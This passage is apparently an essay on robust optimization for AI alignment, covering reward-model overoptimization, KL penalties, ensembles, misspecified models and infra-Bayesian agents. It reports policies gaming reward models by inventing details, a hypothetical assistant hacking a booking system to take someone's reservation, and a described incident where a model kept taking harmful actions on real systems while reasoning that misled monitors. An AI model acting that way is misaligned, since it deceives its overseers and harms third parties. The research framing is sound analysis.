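Before this training, the Qwen policy invented details in 83% of cases and left 10% of the factual questions unanswered, compared with 95% and 21% for the Llama policy. The unmatched share depended mostly on the policy, but the type of bad behaviour depended on the reward model. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to specific claims stated confidently, while the Llama reward model gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look up the answer.

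The gold score levelled off in these runs, but it fell in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward came from written grading criteria. For a policy trained on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

### The KL penalty as an adversary

The KL penalty is usually described as a limit on how far the policy can move, but it is also the solution to a worst-case problem. Let an adversary subtract an error Δ(x, y) from the reward, subject to the condition that the reference policy's average of exp(Δ/λ) is at most 1. Then

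min over Δ of E_π[r − Δ] = E_π[r] − λ KL(π‖π_ref)

To see why, write the difference between the divergence and the adversary's damage as

KL(π‖π_ref) − E_π[Δ/λ] = −E_π[log(π_ref exp(Δ/λ)/π)]

The logarithm is concave, so the right side is at least −log E_ref[exp(Δ/λ)], where E_ref is the average under the reference policy. The adversary's condition makes this lower bound at least 0. The damage E_π[Δ] is therefore at most λ KL, and the adversary reaches this limit by choosing Δ = λ log(π/π_ref).

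The uncertainty set thus contains every reward r − Δ that meets the condition. If the reference policy produces some kind of response with probability p, the reward model can overrate it by at most λ ln(1/p). With λ = 0.1 and p = 10⁻⁶, the limit is 1.4. The set of r-correlated rewards in the previous section allows far larger errors on such rare behaviour.

In the padding example with λ = 0.5, the adversary lowers the padded score from 1 to 0.25 and raises the concise score from 0 to 0.25. The policy then scores 0.25 whichever response it gives, compared with a worst case of 0.10 for the reference policy.

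This guarantee doesn't rule out reward hacking. Suppose people actually value concise answers at 1 and padded ones at 0. This reward is in the set, because the average of exp(Δ/λ) is 0.86. Under it, the trained policy earns 0.55, well above the guaranteed 0.25, but the reference policy earns 0.90. The guarantee covers the policy's reward but not its improvement over the reference policy, because the adversary can also raise the scores of responses that the trained policy produces less often.

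A guarantee of improvement needs another term. If the reward model's error e averages zero under the reference policy, the same argument gives

true gain ≥ proxy gain − λ KL − λ log E_ref[exp(e/λ)]

If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the last term is s²/(2λ). For s = 0.5, this term is 0.25 when λ = 0.5, but 25 when λ = 0.005, the weight Wang and colleagues used. At that weight, the bound guarantees nothing useful. Monteiro Paes and colleagues likewise find that the damage from a wrong reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ.

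In practice, developers choose λ by trial and error, without measuring the reward model's errors, and weak penalties often work better than this bound suggests. In single exploratory runs by Wang and colleagues, with λ = 0.001 the gold score fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, and with λ = 0.01 and 0.05 it fell at most 0.007.

### Ensembles and their minimum

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately for the same task. The designer can treat its members as a finite uncertainty set and score each response by the lowest score any member gives it. This can be more cautious than using the lowest average score under any single member. Suppose one member scores the responses to two prompts 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 under either member, but the average of the minimums is 0. Taking the minimum for each response allows a different member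 to be right about each one, so the effective uncertainty set is rectangular, like the earlier one that assumed different floors in two rooms.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences, and in some experiments the researchers reversed 25% of them to imitate disagreement between people. With reversed labels, preventing overoptimization of a single reward model required a KL penalty weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. When the policy was instead trained on the lowest reward given by any ensemble member, a weight of 0.01 was enough and caused no notable loss in performance.

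The minimum did less well with real human preferences. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found it worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation. The paper also points out that taking the minimum can make the ensemble work like a single model. Adding a constant to all scores for one prompt doesn't affect the fit, so one member can score every response to that prompt 10 points lower than the others do. The minimum then always comes from that member. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with an extra training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

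*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members shared their pretraining, but some errors were common to all members. Chatbots trained for helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats, and summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short.

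### Errors that every member shares

Let the score from member i be r* + c + uᵢ, where r* is the true reward, c is an error that all members share, and uᵢ is that member's own error. The minimum over members is

r* + c + min uᵢ

so the shared error remains in full. A lower confidence bound, such as the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, has the same problem, because c raises every score equally and doesn't change their spread.

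Adding members doesn't help much if their errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that the average of J scores has error variance

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

where σ² is the error variance of one member and ρ is the average correlation between members' errors. With ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and no number of members can bring it below 0.5σ².

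Afrin and Shihab also prove that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. Suppose every member gives a high score to a confident answer about an invented study. The scores would be the same whether the answer is good or all the members overrate a bad one. An agreement check therefore needs outside information about quality.

The two reward models in Wang and colleagues' experiments illustrate both kinds of error. They scored invented details differently, so an ensemble might have discouraged fabrication. But both gave responses that adopted a user's wrong answer about the same proxy score as other responses, although the gold scores of those responses were 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. This shared error persisted but didn't grow during training, presumably because neither model gave extra reward for agreeing with the user.

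Wang and colleagues also tried audits, which replace the proxy score of some responses with the gold score and subtract a penalty if the proxy had overrated them. They raised the audit rate from 2% to 20% and lowered the penalty so that its expected size stayed the same. With this change, separate judge models preferred the policy's responses about 4 percentage points more often. Audits can correct an error that all the proxies share, but only if the auditor doesn't make the same error.

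### A larger penalty where reward models disagree

A designer can also use disagreement to decide where the policy may change. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, assume that each score has an independent error with mean zero and variance σ²(x, y). Their theoretical objective penalizes policy changes more where the scores are more uncertain. This is equivalent to taking the worst case over an ellipsoid of rewards around the estimate. The ellipsoid is wider where the estimated variance is larger, and the designer chooses a multiplier for its overall size. The assumption of independent errors leaves out the shared errors that ensembles can't detect.

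In the experiments, Banerjee and colleagues multiplied the KL penalty on each response by σ². They trained a GPT-2 policy on the average score of ten reward models and used a larger reward model as the true reward. For two other policies, a language model rated the aesthetic value of each response with an interval on a scale from 1 to 100. Training used a random point in the interval, and evaluation used its midpoint. They trained 80 policies with each method in each setting and counted how often the result was worse than the reference policy:

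| Policy | Source of scores | Ordinary penalty | Variance-weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ten reward models | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

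Average true reward did not differ significantly between the two methods in any setting, so the lower risk came without a measurable loss in average quality. Banerjee and colleagues report that all seven reductions in risk are statistically significant. But for the three smallest, a standard test with 80 runs per method gives one-sided p-values of about 0.2, so the evidence is convincing in only the other four settings.

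It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from knowing where the uncertainty is. In the published algorithm, the ordinary penalty has a weight of 1 and the new one a weight of σ². For an interval 20 points wide, σ² is 33, so the new method also keeps the policy much closer to the reference policy. A fairer comparison would give both penalties the same average weight.

### Worst cases over recorded comparisons

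Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. The formula for the optimal policy implies that the reward r equals λ log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. A developer can substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and train the policy directly on the recorded comparisons. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the ensemble minimum to these implied rewards. It fixes the constants by subtracting from each member's implied reward that member's average over other recorded responses to the same prompt.

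Distributionally robust preference optimization instead puts the uncertainty set around the data. The set contains distributions of comparisons close to the recorded one, and training minimizes the policy's loss under the worst of them. For example, if the set allows the weight of any comparison to be multiplied by up to 20, the worst distribution puts all its weight on the 5% of comparisons that the policy fits worst. The objective is then conditional value at risk at the 95% level. The designer chooses the size of the set. A larger set protects minorities of prompts or annotators better but makes the policy fit the typical comparison less well. It can also give wrong labels more influence, because they are often the hardest to fit.

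### When the policy generates its own comparisons

In online alignment, the current policy writes both responses in each pair, and a preference oracle (a group of people or a reward model) chooses between them. If the oracle is biased, the policy learns to write responses that exploit the bias, and the next comparisons contain more of them. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) defines an uncertainty set containing every oracle whose preference probability differs from the observed one by at most ρ on every possible pair.

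Let h be the amount by which training has increased the log-probability of the first response relative to the second, and let β be the KL weight. The loss is −log σ(βh) if the oracle prefers the first response and −log σ(−βh) if it prefers the second. These differ by exactly βh, so changing the preference probability by up to ρ can add at most ρβ|h| to the expected loss. The worst-case loss is therefore

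ordinary loss + ρβ E|h|

where the average is over pairs that the policy generates. For a single pair that the oracle decides 70% to 30%, a robust policy with ρ = 0.075 fits 62.5% instead of 70%. It ignores preferences weaker than 57.5% altogether.

With fixed data, the penalty for simple policies is convex in the parameters, so it has no misleading local minima. Online, changing the parameters also changes which pairs the policy generates, so the penalty is no longer convex. Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm still reaches a nearly stationary point, where small changes to the parameters barely improve the objective, though this point may not be the best one. Halving the squared gradient of a smoothed version of the objective takes about four times as many comparisons. The proof assumes a finite list of responses and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in its parameters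 up to normalization, so it doesn't cover neural language models, although the formula for the worst-case loss still applies to them.

The experiment used 12 candidate responses per prompt and a policy with 7 parameters. Li and colleagues gave the oracle a bias towards a redundant style, which appeared only when that style conflicted with the true reward. With a maximum bias of 0.075 and 10 random seeds, the average results were:

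| Method | Loss under true preferences | Worst-case loss | Average size of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6923 | 0.6960 | 0.4928 |
| Oracle-robust | 0.6931 | 0.6932 | 0.0025 |
| Tuned KL penalty | 0.6930 | 0.6933 | 0.0385 |

The robust method had a lower worst-case loss than the ordinary one on every seed. But a policy identical to the reference policy has h = 0 on every pair, so its loss is ln 2, or 0.6931, whatever the oracle prefers. The robust policy had therefore barely moved from the reference policy, and it lost almost all of the ordinary method's small improvement under true preferences. An ordinary KL penalty gave almost the same result.

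Li and colleagues chose ρ by validation, which selected a value equal to the size of the bias they had introduced. They note that a developer wouldn't know this size in a real application. When the aim was instead to keep the average true reward within 0.001 of the ordinary method's, the right ρ was only 2.5% as large. Like a constant error limit in the traffic example, a uniform ρ is probably too small for unusual responses.

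### An uncertain weight on harm

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the max-min objective beyond sums of rewards. The utility can be any suitable function of how often the policy takes each action in each state, such as a measure of how widely it explores. The uncertainty set contains different versions of this function, and the designer chooses the size of the set. The algorithm is a double loop, as in adversarial training.

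They tested it on a safety task with Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, and a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harm. One existing model scored helpfulness, R, and another scored harm, C. The policy minimized

−R + ξC

while the adversary chose the weight ξ between 0 and a fixed maximum. Each round sampled eight responses per prompt, made ten updates to ξ and then updated the policy. Over five random seeds, the objective fell steadily and then levelled off.

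This shows that training settled down, but not that the chatbot became safer or more robust. Liu and colleagues report no separate scores for helpfulness and harm and no comparison with another method, so any loss in average quality is unknown. They also don't give the maximum value of ξ. Their convergence theorem doesn't cover this task, because it requires the utility to be strongly concave in ξ, and here the utility is linear in ξ.

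The worst case is also simpler than in the general framework, because the adversary chooses the maximum weight if average harm is above zero and chooses zero otherwise. The method therefore maximizes helpfulness with a fixed penalty for exceeding a harm limit. Since only the weight varies within the set, the method treats both scoring models as correct. If the harm model rates a dangerous answer as safe, no weight in the set will discourage the policy from giving it.

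## What happens when the truth lies outside the set

A harm model that rates a dangerous answer as safe is one case of a wider problem, in which the uncertainty set doesn't contain the truth. The assumption that it does is called realizability. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) consider this assumption implausible for agents in the open world. The world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so no set a computer can handle will include a complete description of the world.

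A robustness guarantee applies only to the models in the uncertainty set, so it no longer holds when the true system lies outside that set. The policy may still work, depending on what the set left out.

### Three ways to miss the truth

Suppose the designer of the reactor allows a to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 and treats b = 1 as known. The robust policy is K = −1, with a guaranteed cost of at most 2.67 per step. The truth can lie outside this set in at least three ways:

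- The range is too small. If a is really 1.7, deviations still shrink by 30% per step, but the cost is 3.92, well above the guaranteed limit. From a = 2 upwards the reactor is unstable.
- The set varies the wrong parameter. If a is 1 but b is 2.1, the factor a + bK is −1.1 and the reactor is unstable. Widening the range of a to between 0.1 and 1.9 doesn't help, because the robust policy is still K = −1.
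- The set lacks the right kind of error. Suppose the valve responds one step late, so that x(t+1) = a x(t) − x(t−1) + w(t). For every a in the set, a deviation now oscillates forever without shrinking, and noise makes the variance grow without limit. No choice of a and b in the original model reproduces a delay.

When a = 1, the certainty-equivalent policy for that value (K = −0.62) remains stable despite the delay, with oscillations that shrink by about 21% per step. The designer chose a stronger correction to guard against errors in a, and that made the policy unable to tolerate the delay. A policy that is robust to the errors in its set can therefore be more fragile to errors outside the set than an ordinary policy is.

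More data can narrow down a and b, but it can't repair a model of the wrong form. Lee, Rantzer and Matni (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification*, measured the cost of this for a controller that learns while it runs. The controller models the dynamics as a weighted sum of known matrices and estimates the weights. The true dynamics are close to such a sum but not equal to one, and d measures the gap. Apart from constants, the expected excess cost over T steps is at most

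log² T + √T log T + √d T

The first two terms come from not yet knowing the weights, and their contribution per step becomes negligible as T grows. The last term is a fixed loss at every step, which Lee and colleagues describe as unavoidable unless the controller also adapts the matrices. If d is small, a slightly wrong model still helps early on because it leaves fewer numbers to estimate. Ignoring logarithms, the fixed loss dominates after a time proportional to 1/d, so halving d doubles the period in which the wrong model is useful.

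### Why the data may not reveal it

An engineer can detect some model errors from the logs. The delayed valve would show up there because the next temperature would depend on the last two temperatures instead of only the last one. But other errors can't be detected while the policy stays the same, such as the difference between the two reactors recorded at K = −1.

Under the feedback u = Kx, the system (A, B) behaves exactly like the system (A − EK, B + E) for any matrix E of the right size, because

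(A − EK) + (B + E)K = A + BK

*Reticulating Splines* uses this identity to describe the whole family of systems that fit data from a single gain. For example, take a reactor with a = 1.2 and b = 1 that runs with K = −0.5, and let E = 2. The alternative system has a = 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 and b = 3. Here is what each one does to a deviation in one step:

| Gain K | Factor if a = 1.2, b = 1 | Factor if a = 2.2, b = 3 |
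|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| −1.2 | 0 | −1.4 |

At K = −0.5, even unlimited data can't distinguish the two systems. If the designer believes the first system is the true one and puts little penalty on control effort, the best choice is K = −1.2, which cancels each deviation in one step. In the second system, this gain turns a deviation of 10 degrees into −14 degrees after one step and 19.6 after two.

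Changing the gain slightly, to −0.6, separates the two systems safely. After 100 steps, the estimated factor has a standard error of 0.08 to 0.09, which is usually small enough to tell 0.6 from 0.4. The designer can then solve for both parameters, since factors of 0.7 and 0.6 at the two gains imply b = 1 and a = 1.2.

*Switching Control for Parameter Identifiability of Uncertain Systems* (Battistelli and Tesi, 2015) generalizes this. When the unknown parameters can take any value in a continuous range, a single fixed linear controller is generally not enough to identify them. Under mild conditions on the system, switching among 2M + 1 controllers is enough for almost every choice of controllers, where M is the number of unknown parameters. Adding a test signal to the actions can also help, but it pushes the system away from its target. Switching avoids this, and all the controllers can be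 chosen to keep the system stable under normal conditions. The result still assumes that the true parameters are in a known set.

Some invisible differences don't matter. Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, gives an example with a second input that affects only a state with no memory. Using this input only worsens the objective, so the optimal policy leaves it at zero. An agent following that policy never learns how strong the input is, but doesn't need to know this to act optimally. Liu's condition, also called controller identifiability, holds when every change in the system that is invisible under the optimal policy leaves the optimal gain unchanged.

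For systems close to a known nominal model, this condition determines how fast the smallest achievable worst-case excess cost grows over T steps. It grows no faster than log T if the condition holds, and as √T if it fails. Over a million steps, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000, though the constants multiplying them differ between systems. For a system with one state and a nonzero a, the condition always fails when a and b are both unknown. The policy then has to choose between performing well and learning what it doesn't know, even though the true system is inside the set.

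### Inferring a reward from a wrong model of people

Rewards have a similar identification problem. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants from what they do, so it needs a behavioural model, which is a rule that predicts behaviour from a reward function. One common choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best expected return after that action and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Real people are more complicated, so the true behavioural model is outside the set.

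Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how much harm this does. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. One of their theorems concerns a wrong discount factor and has four conditions:

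1. The behavioural model's predictions stay the same under potential-based shaping with its own discount factor. This is true of Boltzmann rationality and of perfect optimality.
2. The assumed discount factor differs from the person's, by any amount.
3. In at least one state, the choice of action affects what happens next.
4. Every reward function is possible.

Under these conditions, however small the error in the discount factor, the learner can't guarantee any bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. This is no better than the guarantee for a reward function picked at random.

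Their example has three states. A person can go straight from the first to the last, or take a detour through the middle one. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 0, while the detour gives −89.5 at first and then 100. If the person's discount factor is 0.90, the detour is worth −89.5 + 90 = 0.5, so the person usually takes it. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 can explain the same behaviour with a first reward of −90.5, since −90.5 + 91 is also 0.5. But under the person's real discount factor, the inferred rewards make the detour worth −90.5 + 90 = −0.5. An agent that plans with these rewards and the correct discount factor would therefore choose the direct route, even though the person prefers the detour.

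The same theorem holds for errors in the learner's assumed transition probabilities. Another theorem covers small errors in the observed behaviour. If behaviour changes continuously with the reward, and the set contains every reward function of some fixed size, almost identical behaviour can come from almost opposite preferences. With β = 1, someone who prefers tea to coffee by 0.02 chooses tea 50.5% of the time, and someone with the reverse preference chooses it 49.5%. An error in β is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

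These are worst-case results, and the example needs a delayed reward 200 times as large as the preference it reverses. If the designer knew that no delayed reward exceeded 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor could shift the comparison by at most 0.1, too little to reverse a preference of 0.5. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the reward functions in this way, but point out that the true reward must then remain in the restricted set, which is another realizability assumption.

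*Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) describes how such errors could arise in AI systems that learn from human feedback. People may approve of a result because they can't see how the system got it. In one hypothetical example, a user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the assistant hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation. The user sees only the reservation and gives a thumbs up. Other problems come from what training leaves out. A robot that never encountered lava in training has no basis for avoiding it, and a chatbot that gets good ratings for a little persuasion may learn that more persuasion is always better.

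Dragan recommends that systems keep a distribution over possible rewards instead of settling on one. A system that is unsure how to value large amounts of persuasion can then avoid them or ask, because the truth is still among the possibilities it considers. This doesn't help with systematically biased feedback, because the system's model of how people give feedback excludes the truth. If users approve of every stolen reservation, each new rating makes the system more confident in the wrong reward.

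### A test that wasn't a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The incidents took place in exercises that an outside partner built. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and their actions affected real systems.

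The tests omitted this possibility. Anthropic had tested its models in many simulated exercises before release, but none that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. Varying the difficulty of the exercises or the number of simulated machines would not have covered this case, just as no range of values for *a* covers a delayed valve.

The omission doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly wrote that their surroundings were simulated, but the September assessment revised this. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, had considerable evidence that the internet was real. Copies of the model that saw each piece of evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to interpret it correctly. When researchers edited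 the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness. A broader set of tests might have revealed these tendencies before release but wouldn't have removed them.

Anthropic has since added such exercises to its tests. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These rates are hard to interpret because the newer models acted only after stating that the exercise was simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic expects that its tests still have other gaps.

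### Enlarging the set

Adding the missing possibility to the set is the most direct response, and the reactor shows what it can cost. Keep a between 0.5 and 1.5, and let the designer also admit that b is uncertain:

| Range of b | Robust K | Guaranteed cost | Cost if a = 1.5 and b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | −1.00 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 1 to 2.1 | −0.65 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| 0.7 to 2.1 | None | None | None |

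If a is 1.5 and b is 1, the lowest possible cost is 2.63. Protecting against a larger b therefore increases the conservatism in this case from 0.04 to 2.63. If b could also be as low as 0.7, no fixed gain K would stabilize every possible reactor, because the one with a = 1.5 and b = 0.7 requires K below −0.714 and the one with a = 0.5 and b = 2.1 requires K above −0.714.

A designer also has to think of a possibility before including it in the set. In lecture slides, Matni (2025) accordingly assigns "known unknowns" to design before deployment, and finding "unknown unknowns" to monitoring and adaptation during deployment.

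### Adapting after deployment

Robotics engineers already work this way to some extent. *Reticulating Splines* describes a cycle in which they train a policy in a simulator, deploy it, find out what went wrong, add the missing effect to the simulator, and train again. This can correct any of the three kinds of omission, but only if engineers can observe the errors and the system survives them.

The invisible changes in a and b show that we can't assume observability. A monitor can also make the same mistake it is supposed to catch. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they would not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because its written reasoning led them to wrongly treat the exercise as harmless.

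When the true system lies outside the model set, a learning controller usually needs a reliable fallback. The controller that Lee and colleagues study starts with a known policy that stabilizes the true system. If the state or the learned gain ever exceeds a preset limit, the controller stops learning and uses the known policy from then on. This limits the expected cost even when learning goes wrong. But the designer must know that the fallback policy works on the true system, even though the model doesn't describe that system correctly.

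Some mistakes leave an agent no time to fall back. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that most learning algorithms with guarantees on total loss essentially try every kind of behaviour, on the assumption that the bad ones are recoverable. In their setting, each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs. Even with a 99.9% chance of safety per round, the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds is only 37%.

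The agent can ask a mentor what to do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in general, an algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent can also learn it safely while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to Markov decision processes with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. Its agent must also be able to apply what it learns in one state to similar states.

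An agent with a mentor doesn't have to cause disasters to learn about them. But it then depends on the mentor's knowledge, and on recognizing when a situation is different enough to ask. A mentor who also believed the cybersecurity exercise was a simulation would have been of little use.

### Planning with an incomplete description

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making for agents whose models can't contain the whole truth. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published its foundations in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives a probability to each environment it considers and updates these probabilities as data arrive. If the true environment isn't among them, the agent can become very confident in a wrong one.

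An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. For example, it can contain every process in which a slot machine's chance of paying out stays between 30% and 70%, whatever determines the exact chance in each round. The agent assigns no probabilities to the processes in the set, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. It rates each policy by its lower expectation, which is the lowest expected return under any distribution in the set, and chooses the policy with the highest rating. This weakens the realizability requirement, because the agent needs only a correct partial description of the world.

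So far this resembles a robust Markov decision process. The main difference is in how the agent learns from an observation. Suppose a fair coin decides what happens next. After tails, the agent has no choice to make. After heads, it can take a safe return of 0.4 or gamble. There are two models:

- In model A, the gamble pays 1, and tails pays 0.
- In model B, the gamble pays 0, and tails pays 1.

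Before the flip, a plan to gamble after heads has an expected return of 0.5 in both models. The safe plan has an expected return of 0.2 in model A and 0.7 in model B. Its worst case is only 0.2, so the agent should plan to gamble.

Now the coin lands heads. If the agent applies Bayes' rule within each model, the gamble pays 1 or 0, so its guaranteed return is 0. The safe option guarantees 0.4, and the agent abandons its plan even though heads was exactly what the plan was for. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this reversal in three steps:

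1. In each model, keep only the outcomes that agree with the observation, with their original probabilities. Heads keeps its probability of 0.5 in both models.
2. Add the expected return from the excluded outcomes to a stored number, the offset. Tails contributed 0 in model A and 0.5 in model B.
3. Rescale all values so that a certain return of 0 is worth 0 and a certain return of 1 is worth 1.

After the first two steps, the gamble is worth 0.5 in both models, and the safe option is worth 0.2 or 0.7, as before the flip. The last step doubles the guaranteed values to 1 and 0.4 without changing their order. If the set contains only one distribution, the procedure gives the same decisions as Bayes' rule.

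The update makes the agent consistent over time, but some people will find the result strange. After heads, the agent gives up a guaranteed 0.4 for a gamble that may pay nothing, because of what it would have earned after tails.

### The 2026 experiments

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. They tested it on ordinary two-armed bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown odds. When given the same single prior as a Bayesian agent, it behaved identically, which confirmed that the implementation worked as intended.

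In another bandit, the first arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process set the probabilities within these ranges at each step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. Its regret was at most 0.3 per step, while a Bayesian agent whose prior favoured the first arm could have a regret of 0.5 per step. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm, so the experiment mainly shows that the Bayesian choice depends on the prior.

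They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in a box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent can also take a second box, which always contains 1. The agent correctly took only the first box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, and both boxes when it was below. Most reinforcement learning assumes that the environment doesn't respond to the agent's policy in this way. But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

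The most informative experiment involves a trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was better, but gave no probabilities to the safe and risky worlds. The comparison was with two kinds of Bayesian agent. A greedy agent chooses the arm with the highest expected reward, while Thompson sampling draws a model at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts on it. The first five rows are for risky worlds, with a 99% chance of risk when each world was drawn, and the last three for a setting with a 1% chance:

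| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Agent's prior for risk | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 610 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 125 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595 | 950 |
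| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the greedy agent. The arms in a safe world differ by 0.4 per pull, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm. Worst-case rules are conservative, so the agent kept avoiding a trap that usually wasn't there.

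In all of these tests, the truth was inside the set, because the infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses included both the safe and risky worlds. The Bayesian agents failed because they gave the risky worlds too little probability. The experiments therefore demonstrate robustness to a wrong prior, but they don't test what happens when a possibility is missing altogether. Suppose the trap were on the arm that pays less often. None of the infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses includes this, so its caution would lead it to choose the trapped arm.

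## The case for and against worst-case sets as a framework for alignment

Leaving out the trap that actually exists is only one way for a worst-case design to fail. The most ambitious claim for uncertainty sets is that a designer could use one to certify that an agent is aligned. The designer would describe every way in which the environment and the reward might be wrong, then show that the agent behaves acceptably under all of them. This claim needs six premises:

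1. Some failures are irreversible, so good average performance isn't enough.
2. The designer can write the plausible errors down as a set.
3. A policy that guards against the worst member of the set is still useful.
4. Training or proof can secure acceptable behaviour across the whole set.
5. The property that the designer secures is the one that matters.
6. The set stays valid as the agent becomes more capable and changes its surroundings.

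### When average performance is enough

Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical alignment group, has long argued that powerful systems need more than good average performance on the training distribution. A system that fails rarely, or only in new conditions, can still do irreversible damage. Christiano also thinks that if nobody can align AI built with current methods, one of the likeliest explanations is that worst-case performance is too hard to optimize.

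But Christiano has also worked out when averages are good enough. In Christiano's *Low stakes alignment*, a situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions that pass before developers can retrain the system on new data, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to about

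ρk√T

With k = 100 and T = 1,000,000, this comes to 100,000ρ, or a tenth of ρ per decision. That is acceptable if ρ is the loss from a bad film recommendation, and the loss per decision keeps falling as T grows. But a small average loss is no protection if a single decision can destroy more than the system will ever produce.

The argument for this bound assumes that the system trains on a perfect objective. Christiano points out that even in a low-stakes world, things can get worse through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. Worst-case training over environments wouldn't fix that, because the problem is the reward.

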